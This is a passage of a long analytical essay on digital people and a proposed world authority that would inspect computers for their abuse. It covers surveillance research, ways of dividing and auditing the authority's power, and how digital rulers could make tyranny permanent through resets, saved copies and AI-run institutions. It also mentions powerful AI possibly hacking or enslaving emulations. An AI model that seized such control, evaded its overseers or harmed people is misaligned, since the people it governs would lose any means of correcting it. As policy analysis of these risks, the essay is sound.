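A world authority would also have to apply one set of rules to countries that disagree about what governments should punish. Some countries treat blasphemy as a serious crime, while others protect it as a right. If each country could define its own offences, the authority would help some governments persecute people. If the majority defined them for everyone, anyone persecuted under those rules would have nowhere to move.

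### Evidence from existing surveillance

Economists have measured how surveillance affects societies, though nobody has ever searched a digital mind. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) studied facial recognition in China by combining reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats from 2014 to 2020 with records of 28,023 contracts that police and other public security bodies had signed with facial-recognition companies. One contract, for a police department in Heilongjiang Province, required a system that covered at least 30 million people.

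Local police bought more of this technology after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture, an area smaller than a province, rose by one standard deviation (a measure of variation), purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter.

It was harder to find out whether the technology worked, because the police bought most of it where they expected unrest. Some kinds of weather make unrest more likely, so Beraja and colleagues tested whether the same weather led to less unrest in places that had already bought more facial recognition. An extra standard deviation of the technology cut the effect of the weather by about a quarter. Where police had also bought high-resolution cameras, the effect fell by at least half, but cameras without facial recognition made no clear difference. Facial recognition bought by bodies such as hospitals and schools did not reduce unrest either, which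 makes it less likely that the result only reflects well-run areas having both more technology and fewer protests. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the technology was not distributed at random and the main result falls just short of the usual standard of statistical significance in two of its four versions.

Stored camera recordings may be of little use to a government until software can interpret them. Similarly, a monitoring authority that kept copies of everything its inspectors saw might seem harmless for years, then become much more dangerous once somebody worked out how to read political opinions from a pattern of neural connections.

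Police forces that bought facial recognition also hired fewer new officers a year later, and more of those they hired had desk jobs. That is a small step towards Shulman's police force, because a government with fewer officers on the street depends less on their willingness to obey. The contracts also helped the technology spread. Two years after getting its first security contract in an area with recent unrest, a company had produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of almost half, and was three times as likely to start exporting.

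Beraja and colleagues studied local unrest in China, where the government already wanted to suppress it. Their findings suggest that a liberal authority could turn its inspectors against protesters, but provide little evidence about whether it would. The researchers also do not claim that facial recognition is the main reason China's government is stable.

Research on the Stasi shows how long the damage from surveillance can last. In the 1980s the Stasi had about 85,000 regular employees and 142,000 unofficial informers, who kept their ordinary jobs and secretly reported on friends, neighbours and colleagues. Together they made up about one in every 75 East German residents. To study how this affected people after the Stasi was gone, Lichter and colleagues compared counties on either side of the borders between administrative districts. Each Stasi district office chose its own methods, although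 the central government ran almost everything else, so neighbouring counties could have very different numbers of informers for reasons unrelated to their residents. Simply comparing heavily and lightly watched places could have been misleading, because the Stasi might have recruited more informers where people were already discontented.

They then followed people who had lived in those counties in 1989, wherever they moved later. An increase of one standard deviation was about 14 extra informers for every 10,000 residents, compared with an average of 38. People from places with that many more informers:

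- trusted strangers less, by 0.1 standard deviations, when surveyed in 2003 and 2008;
- scored 0.18 standard deviations lower on a measure of how cooperatively they treat others;
- were less interested in politics and less likely to intend to vote;
- earned 84 euros a month less, and spent 1.4 percentage points more of their time unemployed.

These effects are modest for any one person, but they lasted for more than a decade after the Stasi closed. They also leave out any harm the Stasi did in all counties alike, because every county had informers.

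Much of this harm may have come from the Stasi's methods. Its informers were often friends or colleagues of the people they watched. A digital inspector that forgot what it saw would be neither, so it might do less damage to trust between people. The Stasi also used what it learned to deny people university places, block promotions and punish relatives, and the study can't separate the effect of being watched from the effect of the punishments. A monitoring authority that reported only torture might affect society much less, provided people believed that it reported nothing else. But digital people, unlike East Germans, could not keep their thoughts to themselves.

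### Dividing the power

Several restraints might prevent these abuses, and they work against different ones. The table gives a rough judgement of how much each would help.

| Restraint | Seizure by staff | Wider purposes | Theft and sabotage | Bad government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate detection from punishment | Some | Some | Little | Little |
| Divide access keys among rivals | A lot | Some | A lot | Some |
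| Public audit | Some | A lot | Some | Little |
| Watch the watchers | A lot | Little | A lot | Little |
| Narrow legal scope | Little | Some | Little | Little |
| Expiry dates | Little | Some | Little | Some |
| Representation of digital people | Little | Some | Little | Some |

The most obvious restraint is to give detection and punishment to different bodies. Inspectors would report suspected crimes but have no police, and a separate court would decide whether to act. A director of inspections who wanted to seize power could not then pause opponents, but could still mislead the court with false reports. The separation also would not stop an intruder in the inspection system from copying people's files, or a bad government from passing laws that bound both bodies.

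American experience suggests that the separation can be weaker in practice than it looks. Eckersley told Open Philanthropy that the National Security Agency seemed to collect and store email in bulk and to need a warrant only for a human analyst to read messages between Americans. The agency's lawyers may also have allowed software to search the messages and suggest whose accounts to request a warrant for, in which case everyone would have been searched before a judge was involved. Eckersley added that the secret court overseeing the agency had historically approved most requests, often without knowing much about the programmes involved.

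Courts also take time. If a victim is running at 1,000 times normal speed, a one-day wait for a judge adds more than two and a half years to the captivity they experience. Pausing the suspect computer while the judge decided would spare the victim this, but it would give inspectors some power to stop computers without a judge's approval.

Dividing the access keys among rival countries would make abuse harder. Suppose that nine countries each hold one key and that inspectors need any five to open a computer. If thieves have an independent 10% chance of stealing each key, their chance of getting at least five is about 0.09%. But if all nine countries store their keys on the same type of device, and there is a 2% chance that thieves find a flaw that exposes the keys, the risk rises to more than 2%. The countries should therefore build their devices separately.

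The number of keys required also determines who can abuse the system and who can obstruct it. If inspectors need keys from five of nine countries, an alliance of five can search everyone in the other four. If inspectors need eight, any two governments can block a rescue, even if one of them is torturing people.

Rivalry protects people only when a rival gains something by protecting them. The United States might refuse to help China search for Chinese dissidents. It might be more likely to help search for tax evaders, since it would want help finding its own. All nine governments might also agree to stop digital people from moving abroad without permission.

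### Checking how the staff use it

A public audit would let outsiders see how often inspectors used their access and why. The inspection system could record every search in a log that nobody could alter, and independent auditors could publish the totals.

Auditors should look at the results of inspections as well as the stated reasons for them. Eckersley thought intelligence analysts could probably invent a reason that would satisfy an audit in a wide range of cases. An inspector who wanted to read a journalist's files could say that the memory use looked suspicious. Inspectors would find it harder to explain why they had suspected 300 journalists and found no victims on any of their computers.

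Publishing an audit matters as much as conducting it, because the judges who approved the American phone-records programme knew about it for years before the public did. Open Philanthropy's notes also describe letters that let the FBI demand information and make it a crime for the recipient to tell anyone. An authority with that power could hide searches from the people best placed to object. Staff who reported wrongdoing would need legal protection, which Eckersley thought was poor in the United States and apparently good in Iceland.

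Audits defend well against slow changes but poorly against a sudden seizure of power. If the director's copies ran at 1,000 times normal speed, each would do about 250 years of work between quarterly reports.

The authority could also have its inspectors inspected. If the inspectors were digital, checkers could directly examine the software running their minds, as Shulman suggests for loyalty tests. Investigators have never been able to do this with human police officers. Inspectors could agree to it before taking the job, which would make it easier to justify than reading an ordinary citizen's mind. The joint teams from rival countries are one version of this idea, and would make both theft and a seizure of power harder.

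If a second team watches the first, someone also needs to watch the second. Adding a third team above them only moves the problem to whoever is at the top. It would be better for two teams to watch each other, as long as they were copied from different people and answered to different governments. Two teams of copies of the same person might make the same mistake or join the same conspiracy.

Relying on politicians to oversee a monitoring authority would be risky. Lichter and colleagues cite historical accounts that the leaders of East Germany's ruling party did not control the Stasi from the mid-1950s onwards, although it existed to keep them in power. Oversight also would not help against a bad law, because it would only confirm that the inspectors were enforcing that law correctly.

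### Limits written into law

The law that created the authority could restrict it to a short list of crimes, such as torturing digital people or running them without their consent. Courts could refuse to hear evidence of any other crime that an inspector came across, so police would have no reason to ask for it. Engineers could build inspection software that could report only the crimes on the list.

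The phone-records programme shows how far officials can stretch a single word when they argue their case in secret. A monitoring authority might one day stretch "torture" to include a strict religious upbringing, and "without consent" to cover any digital person it judged to be brainwashed. Banning secret interpretations would do more to prevent this than lengthening the definitions.

Older privacy rules could also leave gaps. American courts have held that police don't need a warrant to search some records that a person has given to a third party, such as a bank. In 2015 Eckersley called it an open question whether this rule applied to data stored on other people's servers, and the Supreme Court has since limited the rule for phone location records. If a court applied the rule to a digital person on a rented server, police could read that person's mind without a warrant.

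Lawmakers could also make the authority's powers expire after a few years unless they voted to renew them. Supporters would then have to show that the inspections had found real victims, and a new parliament could end a bad programme by not renewing it. Expiry dates have a mixed record in the United States, where Congress set them for 16 surveillance powers in 2001 but made 14 of those powers permanent in 2006. It kept renewing the other two, apart from a brief gap in 2015, until they lapsed in March 2020.

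If the legal power ended, the registries, the keys and the features built into every chip would still exist, and a later government could start using them again within days. Engineers could make the inspectors' keys stop working on the expiry date, but an abuser who knew the date could wait for it. Five years between votes would also feel like 50 years to someone running at ten times normal speed, and like 5,000 years at 1,000 times normal speed.

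### A say for digital people

Digital people would have the most to lose from a bad authority, because its inspectors would be searching their minds and not just their computers. It would therefore be unfair to leave the decisions to everyone else. Bradley and Saad count this kind of exclusion among the wrongs done to Emma, who lives under laws and economic rules that she cannot influence. She cannot vote, own property or sign a contract. They argue that anyone with an ordinary adult's abilities has a strong interest in having a say.

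Digital representatives on the authority's council would know better than anyone else what an inspection felt like. They could object when governments tried to add new crimes to the list, and vote against renewing powers that had done more harm than good.

Elections would be easy to manipulate, however. If every copy had a vote, the owner of a large data centre could win by copying one obedient person a million times. If all copies of a person shared one vote, people who had lived separate lives for decades would have only one vote between them. The people who most needed protection would probably not vote, because their owners would not let them. Advocates could represent captives, as they now represent young children in court, but they would have to guess the wishes of people they had never met.

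Digital representatives would also face a risk that human politicians do not, because the director's inspectors might be able to read their minds. If a representative began to suspect the director of planning a coup, the director could learn of the suspicion before the representative had told anyone, and might then find a reason to pause the representative. Digital judges, auditors and key-holders would face the same risk.

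If the authority's overseers were digital people, its inspectors could read their thoughts. The authority could exempt the overseers' computers from inspection, but anyone who got a computer onto the exempt list could hide a captive on it. Biological overseers could meet in person, keep records on paper and protect their thoughts from the inspectors, but they would think at normal speed while the people they supervised might think a thousand times as fast. Rival countries could instead inspect the digital overseers' computers while the authority stayed out. These overseers could keep up with the staff, but the arrangement would work only as long as some countries were strong enough to keep the authority out of computers it wanted to search.

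## Whether an abusive authority could be made permanent

No modern totalitarian government has yet lasted a century. Hitler's lasted just over twelve years. The Khmer Rouge, which killed about a quarter of Cambodia's population, ruled for less than four. The Soviet Communist Party held power for 74 years, and the Kim family has ruled North Korea since 1948. If the restraints on a monitoring authority failed, it might also fall eventually, but that would depend on what brought down earlier regimes and whether the same things could happen to a world authority run by digital people.

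### How tyrannies have ended

Some governments became less brutal after their rulers died. Killings inside the Soviet Union fell greatly after Stalin's death in 1953, and after Mao's death in 1976 Deng Xiaoping let most Chinese people return to fairly normal lives. A ruler's death can also start a fight over who succeeds him. Within months of Stalin's death, his lieutenants arrested Lavrenty Beria, the head of the secret police, and later had him shot.

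Officials can also stop believing in the system, or at least become unwilling to kill for it, as the police and soldiers in Leipzig did in 1989. This makes revolt easier. In Romania the same year, the army changed sides during an uprising, and soldiers shot the dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu on Christmas Day. The economist Ludwig von Mises thought even a dictator has to give the public what it wants, because an unpopular one will fall. Bryan Caplan (2008), an economist at George Mason University, argues that the threat of revolt restrains dictators much less than Mises believed.

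Foreign armies have ended other tyrannies, including those of the Nazis and the Khmer Rouge. A richer and freer neighbour can also weaken a tyranny without fighting, once the tyranny's officials see how the neighbour's people live.

In *The totalitarian threat*, a chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (edited by Bostrom and Ćirković, 2008), Caplan considers whether these governments were bound to fall or humanity was just lucky. In extracts he posted on the blog Econlib (2005), he argues that a totalitarian government lasts only if each generation of leaders finds successors who still believe in it. But if it has freer rivals, it has to let promising officials learn from the outside world or fall dangerously behind, and some of those officials then stop believing. Caplan calls this the totalitarian dilemma.

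A totalitarian world government would not face the dilemma, because it would have no rivals to keep up with. It could raise its future leaders in ignorance of anything better, which would make succession easier, and it would face no threat of invasion. Caplan concludes that the great political danger is movement towards world government, and the great technological danger is anything that helps solve the problem of succession. A world authority staffed by digital people could pose both dangers.

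In a passage from the chapter, quoted in his Econlib post (2008), Caplan gives a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for a thousand years or more. In the chapter, he also puts the chance at 0.1% if the number of independent countries does not fall, and at 25% if it falls to one. He warns people who want countries to unite against global threats that "unification itself is the greater threat".

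These numbers are guesses by one economist, Caplan, who says he has never lost sleep over the danger. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours, in *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, puts the chance of a totalitarian government lasting for many millennia or forever at below 1%, using what it calls a highly simplified calculation. Caplan's estimate is most useful for the gap between 0.1% and 25%, which shows how much he expects rival countries to keep tyranny in check.

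Caplan also argues from history that people underrate inaction. Countries that did nothing in particular about poverty in the twentieth century often grew rich, while some that waged "total war" on it starved. By analogy, governments might do more harm by building a monitoring authority than by doing nothing about the abuse of digital people. But economic growth reduced poverty without anyone planning it, whereas the same growth would give abusers more and cheaper computers.

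A reader who commented on Caplan's 2005 post argued in favour of world government that it would leave a would-be dictator without a foreign enemy to justify emergency powers. This might help a little, although a dictator can also use enemies at home, as Stalin often did.

### What changes when the rulers are software

Most things that have ended tyrannies would work less well against digital rulers. Karnofsky's *Weak point in “most important century”: lock-in* considers how digital people would affect each of the forces that have kept societies changing. He calls his earlier discussion of the subject "pretty hand-wavy" and is still far from confident.

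Digital rulers need not age, but people disagree about how much that would matter by itself. Caplan told the 80,000 Hours podcast that there was an 80% chance Stalin would still be ruling Russia if his attempts to extend his life had worked. Sandberg, the next guest, disagreed, arguing that stopping ageing might not change dictatorships much because few dictators die of natural causes. The people around them usually get tired of waiting and remove them. Jacob Nyrup, a political scientist at the University of Oslo, reports that the average age of dictators has risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, while that of democratic leaders has stayed at about 55. The rise could be due to better medicine or to dictators getting better at holding on to power.

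Saved copies would help a digital ruler more, because they could also keep the ruler's ministers loyal. Suppose that on the first of each month the ruler restores every minister from a copy saved just after that minister passed a loyalty test. The ministers would forget any plot they had begun, so they could not carry out one that took longer than a month to organise.

In a passage of his chapter that he quotes in Bet On It's *Genetic Engineering Is Reproductive Freedom*, Caplan worries that a totalitarian government could use genetic tests to find likely sceptics when choosing officials. Genes explain only part of a person's politics, so these tests would often be wrong. A government could predict behaviour much more reliably by running new copies from a saved copy of someone who had already proved loyal.

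The ruler's own mind would be harder to keep from changing. An unaging ruler might mellow over several centuries or lose interest in ruling. Restoring the ruler from a saved file would prevent that, but somebody else would have to do it and would briefly have complete power over the ruler.

Karnofsky also expects the wider population to change less. Much of history's change has come from young people with different values replacing old ones. If nobody had to die and there was no room for newcomers, a digital society might keep the same members indefinitely. Digital people would also need few resources, so droughts and shortages would be less likely to bring down their government.

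Control of the virtual environment could make a society more stable than any police force could. Karnofsky's example of a ruler who reprograms a whole community's environment, in Cold Takes' *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal (Final Section)*, goes roughly as follows:

1. A community of digital people forms its own government, after persuading or overpowering the government it used to live under.
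2. The new government turns authoritarian and repeals the laws that protect basic rights.
3. Its head gets access to the program that runs everyone's environment, or sends robots to alter the server.
4. From then on, the program blocks any action that would change who is in power. If a change happens anyway, the program restores an earlier state.
5. People outside could still hack or destroy the server. But after a long period of settling space, it may be light-years from anyone who would want to.

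The ruler of this community could let everyone read a banned leaflet, see who joined the uprising, and then restore the community to its saved state from the previous morning, whereas an ordinary censor has to find the leaflet before too many people read it.

In Karnofsky's example, the server's distance matters because it keeps outsiders away. A world authority might not need that distance, since it would already control every computer and army on Earth.

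### Keeping a goal unchanged for millions of years

Even if a government kept its power, its goals might slowly change as people passed them on. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of intellectual work people do, could prevent this too. They think institutions run by such AI could faithfully pursue almost any chosen goal for millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

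They argue that a digital institution could preserve its founders' intentions better than a written constitution, whose words later judges may read differently. It could store far more detail about what the founders meant, including entire minds that understood it. When a question came up that nobody had foreseen, the institution could run one of those minds and ask it.

Computers can also correct errors in whatever they store. In the simplest method, the institution keeps several copies, compares them regularly, and replaces any copy that differs from the majority. Suppose each copy has an independent 1% chance of damage in a given year. With three copies, two must fail in the same year to defeat the majority, and the chance of that is about 0.03%. With eleven copies, six must fail. The chance is

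462 × 0.01^6 × 0.99^5 ≈ 0.00000004%,

where 462 is the number of ways to choose six copies out of eleven. A failure would be likely about once in two billion years. The AI systems that carry out the goal could check one another in a similar way, and restore any whose values had drifted.

A shared flaw could make all the copies fail at once, as with the access keys divided among rival countries, and a rebel who knew about the system would attack all the copies together. Error correction also preserves any mistake in the original.

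Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe what would be feasible with enough investment, and they don't claim that anyone will do it. AI systems would have to pursue the goals their makers intended, which nobody yet knows how to guarantee. The institution would also have to be able to defend itself, which the three think would be possible if a large majority of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up and gave it the means. Even then, an outside intervention, such as one by an alien civilisation, could end it.

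A world monitoring authority would meet much of the second condition from the start, because countries would have created it to be stronger than any of them.

### Whether tyranny would cost too much

Hanson doubts that a digital tyranny would last while it had competitors. In *Will Tech Help Totalitarians?*, a reply to Karnofsky on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, he assumes that governments fall when enough people with military power coordinate a rebellion. Totalitarian governments pay for spies, censors and loyal schools to prevent that coordination. He argues that freer rivals pull ahead over time because they don't have these costs.

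Hanson thinks new technology would change this less than people expect. Anyone with access to the computers that run emulations could probably read the surface of the emulations' minds, but he sees little advantage in that over hearing everything they say. Rebels could speak indirectly, and lazy, corrupt or sympathetic officials might help them.

Resets would be even more expensive than spies. In the economy Hanson describes, emulations do nearly all the work, including building the computers they run on. If a ruler restored a chip factory's staff from ten-year-old files, the staff would only know how to run the factory as it was then. A rival whose workers kept what they had learned would soon be far ahead. Hanson also expects emulations to become less flexible with experience and eventually retire, so younger minds would keep replacing older ones even if nobody died.

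Karnofsky replied in the comments on Overcoming Bias that a government might be able to make some things permanent without becoming much less competitive, however terrible they were for the people living under them. Modern governments have differed widely in how they treat their citizens and have still been able to compete economically and militarily. A rule that one family must always hold power, for example, need not reduce factory output. Karnofsky also thought several moderate advantages could add up. If defence were just easy enough, a few governments with similar aims might prefer settling empty parts of space to fighting, and each could then do as it liked at home.

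Hanson's post had allowed for two exceptions, a world government and a society so easy to defend that it can ignore its rivals. Hanson replied that Karnofsky needed to show that one of these was likely, unless he could offer another plausible route to lock-in. To Hanson, the ability to reset virtual environments seemed irrelevant to showing this.

Karnofsky disagreed. He would worry much more about lock-in if rulers could reset environments than if they had only today's technology, given some combination of a world government, close coordination between a few governments and easily defended space settlements. He added that a complete reset was an extreme example, since a ruler could reset people's minds but keep particular information, such as their research results. Less would then be lost in a reset, though perhaps not much less, because a worker's skills are harder to store separately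 than a research report. His earlier point is more persuasive, because a rule about who holds power that is easy to maintain may not need resets.

He still considers competition the weakest point in his argument. Scientific progress could end ageing and bad harvests, but it wouldn't obviously stop governments from attacking one another, and the threat of attack could keep the world changing. He suggests three ways this threat might fade. The first country to automate scientific research could gain the equivalent of a lead of several centuries in a few months, and use it to dominate the others. The major powers could divide the galaxy between them and promise not to invade. Or settlements in space might turn out to be very hard to attack.

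This is little reassurance about a world monitoring authority, because Hanson makes an exception for world governments. Without outside competition, they might be able to bear enormous losses to stay in power indefinitely, and he says this worries him. He also expects most emulations to live in one or a few big cities, which would make a world government easier to form.

### A model of capture and recovery

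A simple model shows how much depends on whether people could ever escape. Suppose a world authority is always either decent or tyrannical. Each year a decent authority has a chance *h* that someone captures it, by any of the routes described earlier, and a tyrannical one has a chance *r* that people recover control. In the long run captures and recoveries balance, so if *p* is the share of time under tyranny,

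(1 − p) × h = p × r, which gives p = h ÷ (h + r).

| Yearly chance of capture | Yearly chance of recovery | How long a tyranny lasts on average | Long-run share of time under tyranny |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 20 years | 17% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 20 years | 2% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 1,000 years | 91% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1,000 years | 50% |
| 1% or 0.1% | 0 | Forever | Approaches 100% |

The first two rows resemble the history of individual countries, where tyrannies come and go. If digital rulers made recovery fifty times less likely, as in the third and fourth rows, even an authority that became tyrannical only once in a thousand years on average would be tyrannical half the time.

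If recovery is impossible, any constant yearly risk of capture eventually leads to permanent tyranny, and good safeguards only delay it. If the yearly risk is h, the chance of capture within *n* years is 1 − (1 − h)^n. With a 1% yearly risk, that chance is 63% within a century. With a 0.1% risk, it is about 10% within a century and 63% within a thousand years.

Karnofsky makes the same point informally. Many governments that could make themselves permanent would choose not to, but each new government could choose differently, and one that wants permanence might need only a few years to achieve it. He adds that fast digital people could experience a great deal of time before this century ends. If the plotters run at 1,000 times normal speed, and the risk grows with the time they experience instead of calendar time, a century's worth of risk would build up in about five weeks.

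The yearly risks in the table are invented, and they are much higher than Caplan's. He estimated a 25% risk over a thousand years in a world with one country, which is about 0.03% a year, or 3% a century, if the risk is spread evenly. But he counted only tyrannies that last at least a thousand years, so his figure leaves out any that people would overthrow sooner.

The model also assumes that the risk of capture never changes. Suppose instead that it starts at 1% a year and that better institutions cut it by a twentieth every year. The chance that the authority is ever captured is then only about 18%. So even if capture were irreversible, permanent tyranny would not be inevitable, as long as the risk fell quickly enough.

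### Permanent harm without an authority

Refusing to create a world authority would also risk permanent disaster, because the abuse that the authority was meant to prevent might become irreversible.

Widespread private abuse seems easier to end than a world tyranny. Slavery existed for thousands of years, but governments across the Americas abolished it during the nineteenth century, with Brazil the last to do so in 1888. Competing owners have no common army, and a government that once allowed the abuse can outlaw it, so the chance of recovery in the model stays above zero.

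But digital captives could do much less to bring about that change themselves. Enslaved people in Haiti won their freedom by revolt, and Frederick Douglass escaped from Maryland and persuaded audiences on both sides of the Atlantic. A captive on a private server could not revolt, or escape and speak to the public.

In the comments on Hanson's post, people argued about whether the market would protect emulations. Hanson compared server owners to landlords, who have little power when tenants can move out. A commenter replied that landlords treat good tenants well because they are hard to replace, whereas a server owner could copy the most productive and least demanding emulation whenever a place opened up. Another objected that governments restrain modern landlords, while a medieval lord who made the law on his own land could forbid his tenants to leave. Hanson's comparison works for emulations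 who have a right to move. Under the server-owner rule they would have no such right, so the market would not protect them until a government gave them one.

Even after abolition, officials might never find every stolen file. But most victims would be free, and no one could say that of victims under a permanent world tyranny.

A competitive race would be much harder to stop than a tyranny, because a tyrant can decide to be kinder, while a competitor who does so loses ground to those who don't. Karnofsky describes a future in which governments can control everything about their societies except military competition from others. The most ambitious, productive and aggressive digital people might populate most of the galaxy and do little except struggle for more resources. Once the competitors are spread over many light-years, they may never be able to agree to end the race.

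A small group could also take lasting control without inspecting any computers. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, described a scenario in which American voters keep electing whichever candidate offers them the most money, while a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment and shape what people believe. The public accepts this because it is getting rich. There might then be no revolt to suppress, and people might never notice that democracy had ended.

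Suppose the yearly chance of permanent tyranny is 0.1% with an authority, and the yearly chance of an irreversible race is 0.3% without one. Over a century, these risks grow to about 10% and 26%, so the authority is safer. If the yearly risks were swapped, the authority would be more dangerous. Nobody has good enough evidence to say which case is closer to the truth, and people who disagree about the authority may just have different guesses about these two numbers.

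### Making basic rights permanent

The methods that could keep a tyrant in power could also be used to prevent tyranny. Karnofsky suggests on Cold Takes that a virtual environment could block any attempt to set up a dictatorship, or make certain basic rights impossible to remove. Programmers could also make it impossible for one digital person to send another the signals that correspond to a punch or a gunshot, so nobody in that environment would need police to protect them from violence.

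Some countries try to make rights permanent by law. Germany's 1949 constitution forbids amendments that would abolish the protection of human dignity or the basic principles of democracy. Its drafters had watched the Nazis dismantle an earlier democracy partly through legislation. But the ban works only if judges and officials are willing to enforce it, whereas a virtual environment could enforce its rules automatically.

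It is hard to decide what to make permanent. If a parliament in 1800 had been able to lock in its best moral ideas, it would probably have denied women the vote forever. Karnofsky warns against locking values in hastily. He hopes that a society would first become fair, prosperous and much wiser than ours, and only then make those qualities last. But waiting gives less patient people time to lock in something worse.

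A more modest approach would make permanent only the rules that let people change the others. These might include regular elections, a right to move to another server, and a ban on restoring officials or voters to earlier states against their will. Karnofsky mentions a similar future, in which people take measures to preserve diversity and some randomness. If such measures worked, people could always recover from an abusive authority.

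But somebody would have to write the program that enforced these rules on every government, and a mistake or hidden instruction in it would be as permanent as the rights. The right to leave would also protect people less under a single authority. One objection, in a case against world government published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, is that people harmed by such a government's policies could not "vote with their feet". A world authority could guarantee every digital person the right to move to another server, but it would govern that server too.

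## Protections that do not need a world government

The right to move to another server protects a digital person more if the new server is governed by someone other than whoever governs the old one, so there is good reason to look for protections that keep countries, server companies and digital people independent of one another. Each of these protections has to cope with theft, so it helps to test them all on the same case. Suppose a technician copies the file of a digital woman called Ana and sells it to a man abroad, who has enough computers to run her and ignores every rule. What would each protection do for the copy he runs?

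### Legal rights

Karnofsky's hopeful scenario in the *Digital People FAQ* depends on regulators who act before the first upload. They make digital people full legal persons, who belong neither to their creators nor to the server company, and they add some starting rules:

- Everyone begins with a prepaid contract that keeps them running for a long time if they want it, for example until 100 years after their biological original was born.
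- Someone must tell them that they are digital, explain what is going on and show them how to contact key people. At first, only adults may make digital copies of themselves.
- They start with some money, in an environment free of violence and suffering.
- The server owner needs their consent for any significant change to that environment, and also the consent of anyone else it would affect.
- The owner must stop running anyone who asks to stop existing.

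Under the contract, digital people may copy themselves only if they can give each copy the same guarantees, and a copy owes its creator nothing. This would discourage making copies for short jobs and then discarding them. If hardware for one digital person rents for $1 an hour, an employer who wanted a copy of a thirty-year-old for one hour would have to pay for 70 years of hardware, or about $613,000. Countries without the rule would gain an advantage.

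The contract would also have to guarantee a minimum running speed. Karnofsky mentions temporary copies that work fast and then retire at a slow speed. A company that ran its retired workers at a hundredth of normal speed could keep a 70-year promise while giving them about eight months of experience.

Other rules have gaps too. An owner stuck with an expensive contract could make a digital person miserable enough to ask to be shut down, so an outsider should hear the request. Unless the law also covers saved files, the owner could stop running a person on Monday and restart them from Sunday's file. Companies paid in advance can also fail. When the British funeral-plan company Safe Hands collapsed in 2022, about 46,000 customers had already paid for funerals it could no longer provide. A digital person whose company failed this way would lose their life, so an independent trustee should hold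 the money and be able to move them to another server.

Chomanski concludes that the vulnerability of emulations is more a problem of institutional design than of individual ethics. Karnofsky's rules fit that view because they would protect digital people from owners who aren't especially kind. The rules would do the most good in large companies, which have money to lose and staff who might report violations. But Karnofsky also lets large groups of digital people form virtual states that set and change their own regulations. A virtual state could repeal all these protections unless its members kept a right to leave.

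Ana's buyer would break all the rules. He would still be a kidnapper under the law, which could make his crime less profitable by requiring companies that buy digital work to check who did it. But the law would not reveal where she was. Karnofsky expects digital people's numbers and speed to make them the main political and military powers, so free digital people might look for her themselves. They would have more reason than biological voters to care about captives like Ana, though people have often ignored the suffering of others very like themselves.

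### Keeping computers and files secure

Whether a thief could get Ana's file, and the computers to run it, depends on computer security. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, argue that the overall danger of emulation also depends closely on the contest between attackers and defenders. Emulation looks comparatively safe if owners can enforce their property rights in computing time, but it is more likely to destabilise relations between countries if computing time is easy to steal.

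Stolen computing time would be unusually valuable to an emulation, because the emulation could use it to run a copy of itself that could help steal more. If each copy took a month to steal enough computing time for one more, a single copy would become 4,096 in a year. An emulation that had to rent its computers could copy itself only as fast as its income allowed, and other people could refuse to deal with it.

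In his conversation with Open Philanthropy, Eckersley warned that groups of emulations with reason to fear one another may have an incentive to attack first, and that the attacks could escalate unexpectedly. Good security would weaken that incentive, since a group that could protect its own computers would have less to gain from attacking first.

Security also affects whether scientists should publish their methods. Eckersley and Sandberg think that openness makes emulation safer if the computers running emulations can be kept secure. Outsiders can then look for mistakes in the software, and a secret project is less likely to get far ahead of everyone else. But if serious security flaws are unavoidable, openness may be more dangerous, because anyone who breaks into a data centre could use the published software. Ana's buyer would need only her file and some computers, but if the software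 were secret, he would also have to steal the emulator.

Eckersley and Sandberg point to arguments that computers may be securable, and tentatively recommend open science and free software. This is the weakest part of their case. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) describes cyberspace as favoring attackers overall and making information easy to copy. A participant in the forum thread *Link; Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* says that if powerful AI comes before emulation, it could probably hack or enslave an emulation relatively easily.

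Defenders can add more layers of protection, but attackers can try more often. Suppose a server has three layers, each of which stops 90% of the attacks that reach it. One attack in a thousand gets through. After a thousand independent attacks, the chance that at least one has succeeded is

1 − 0.999^1,000 ≈ 63%.

A fourth layer would cut the chance of a leak to about 10%, but ten thousand attacks would bring it back to 63%. A single leak is enough to defeat the protection, and software that can keep attacking with few resources and without stopping makes an eventual leak much more likely.

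A stronger defence would make the stolen file useless. Eckersley told Open Philanthropy that engineers could build computers that keep data encrypted at every level, but that nobody does because such machines are less convenient. Fully homomorphic encryption would go furthest, though it is still far too slow to run a person. *Homomorphic Encryption Breakthrough* explains that it lets even someone you don't trust compute with your encrypted data without being able to read it. This could hide a captive from inspectors, but it could also protect Ana from a thief.

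If homomorphic encryption ever became fast enough to run a digital person, Ana's buyer would have her file but not her key. He could run the program and even alter it, but he could not read her work or watch what happened to her, which would remove the motive of both an employer and a sadist. She would still not be completely safe. *Homomorphically encrypted consciousness and its implications* explores the possibility that a person running under encryption might still be conscious, in which case careless changes could hurt her without anyone seeing it. The protection would also fail if a technician stole the key along with the file.

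Engineers could instead tie the file to one machine. Dragonsphere Report's *Pre-Investigation into Security Requirements for Future Brain Emulations* (2021), by a blogger who admits to only a modest computing education, suggests physically unclonable functions. These use tiny accidental differences between chips, which even the manufacturer can't reproduce, to generate a key that exists on only one chip. The buyer's computers would then be unable to read a copy of Ana's file.

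But chips wear out, and Ana would die with hers unless somebody could move her. Anyone who could move her could also copy her. The lock would also stop a rescuer from removing her from a bad owner's machine, so she would want to choose who held the spare key before anyone uploaded her.

Ana could not easily check the arrangements afterwards. In *Verifying Privacy as an Upload/AI?*, Witham (1993) asked two mailing lists how a program could know that it had privacy, even if tamper-proof computers and strong encryption existed. A computer's owner who controls everything Ana sees could show her a convincing but false security certificate. She would need friends outside to inspect the hardware, and a way to confirm that their messages really came from them.

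### Guarding scanners and scan files

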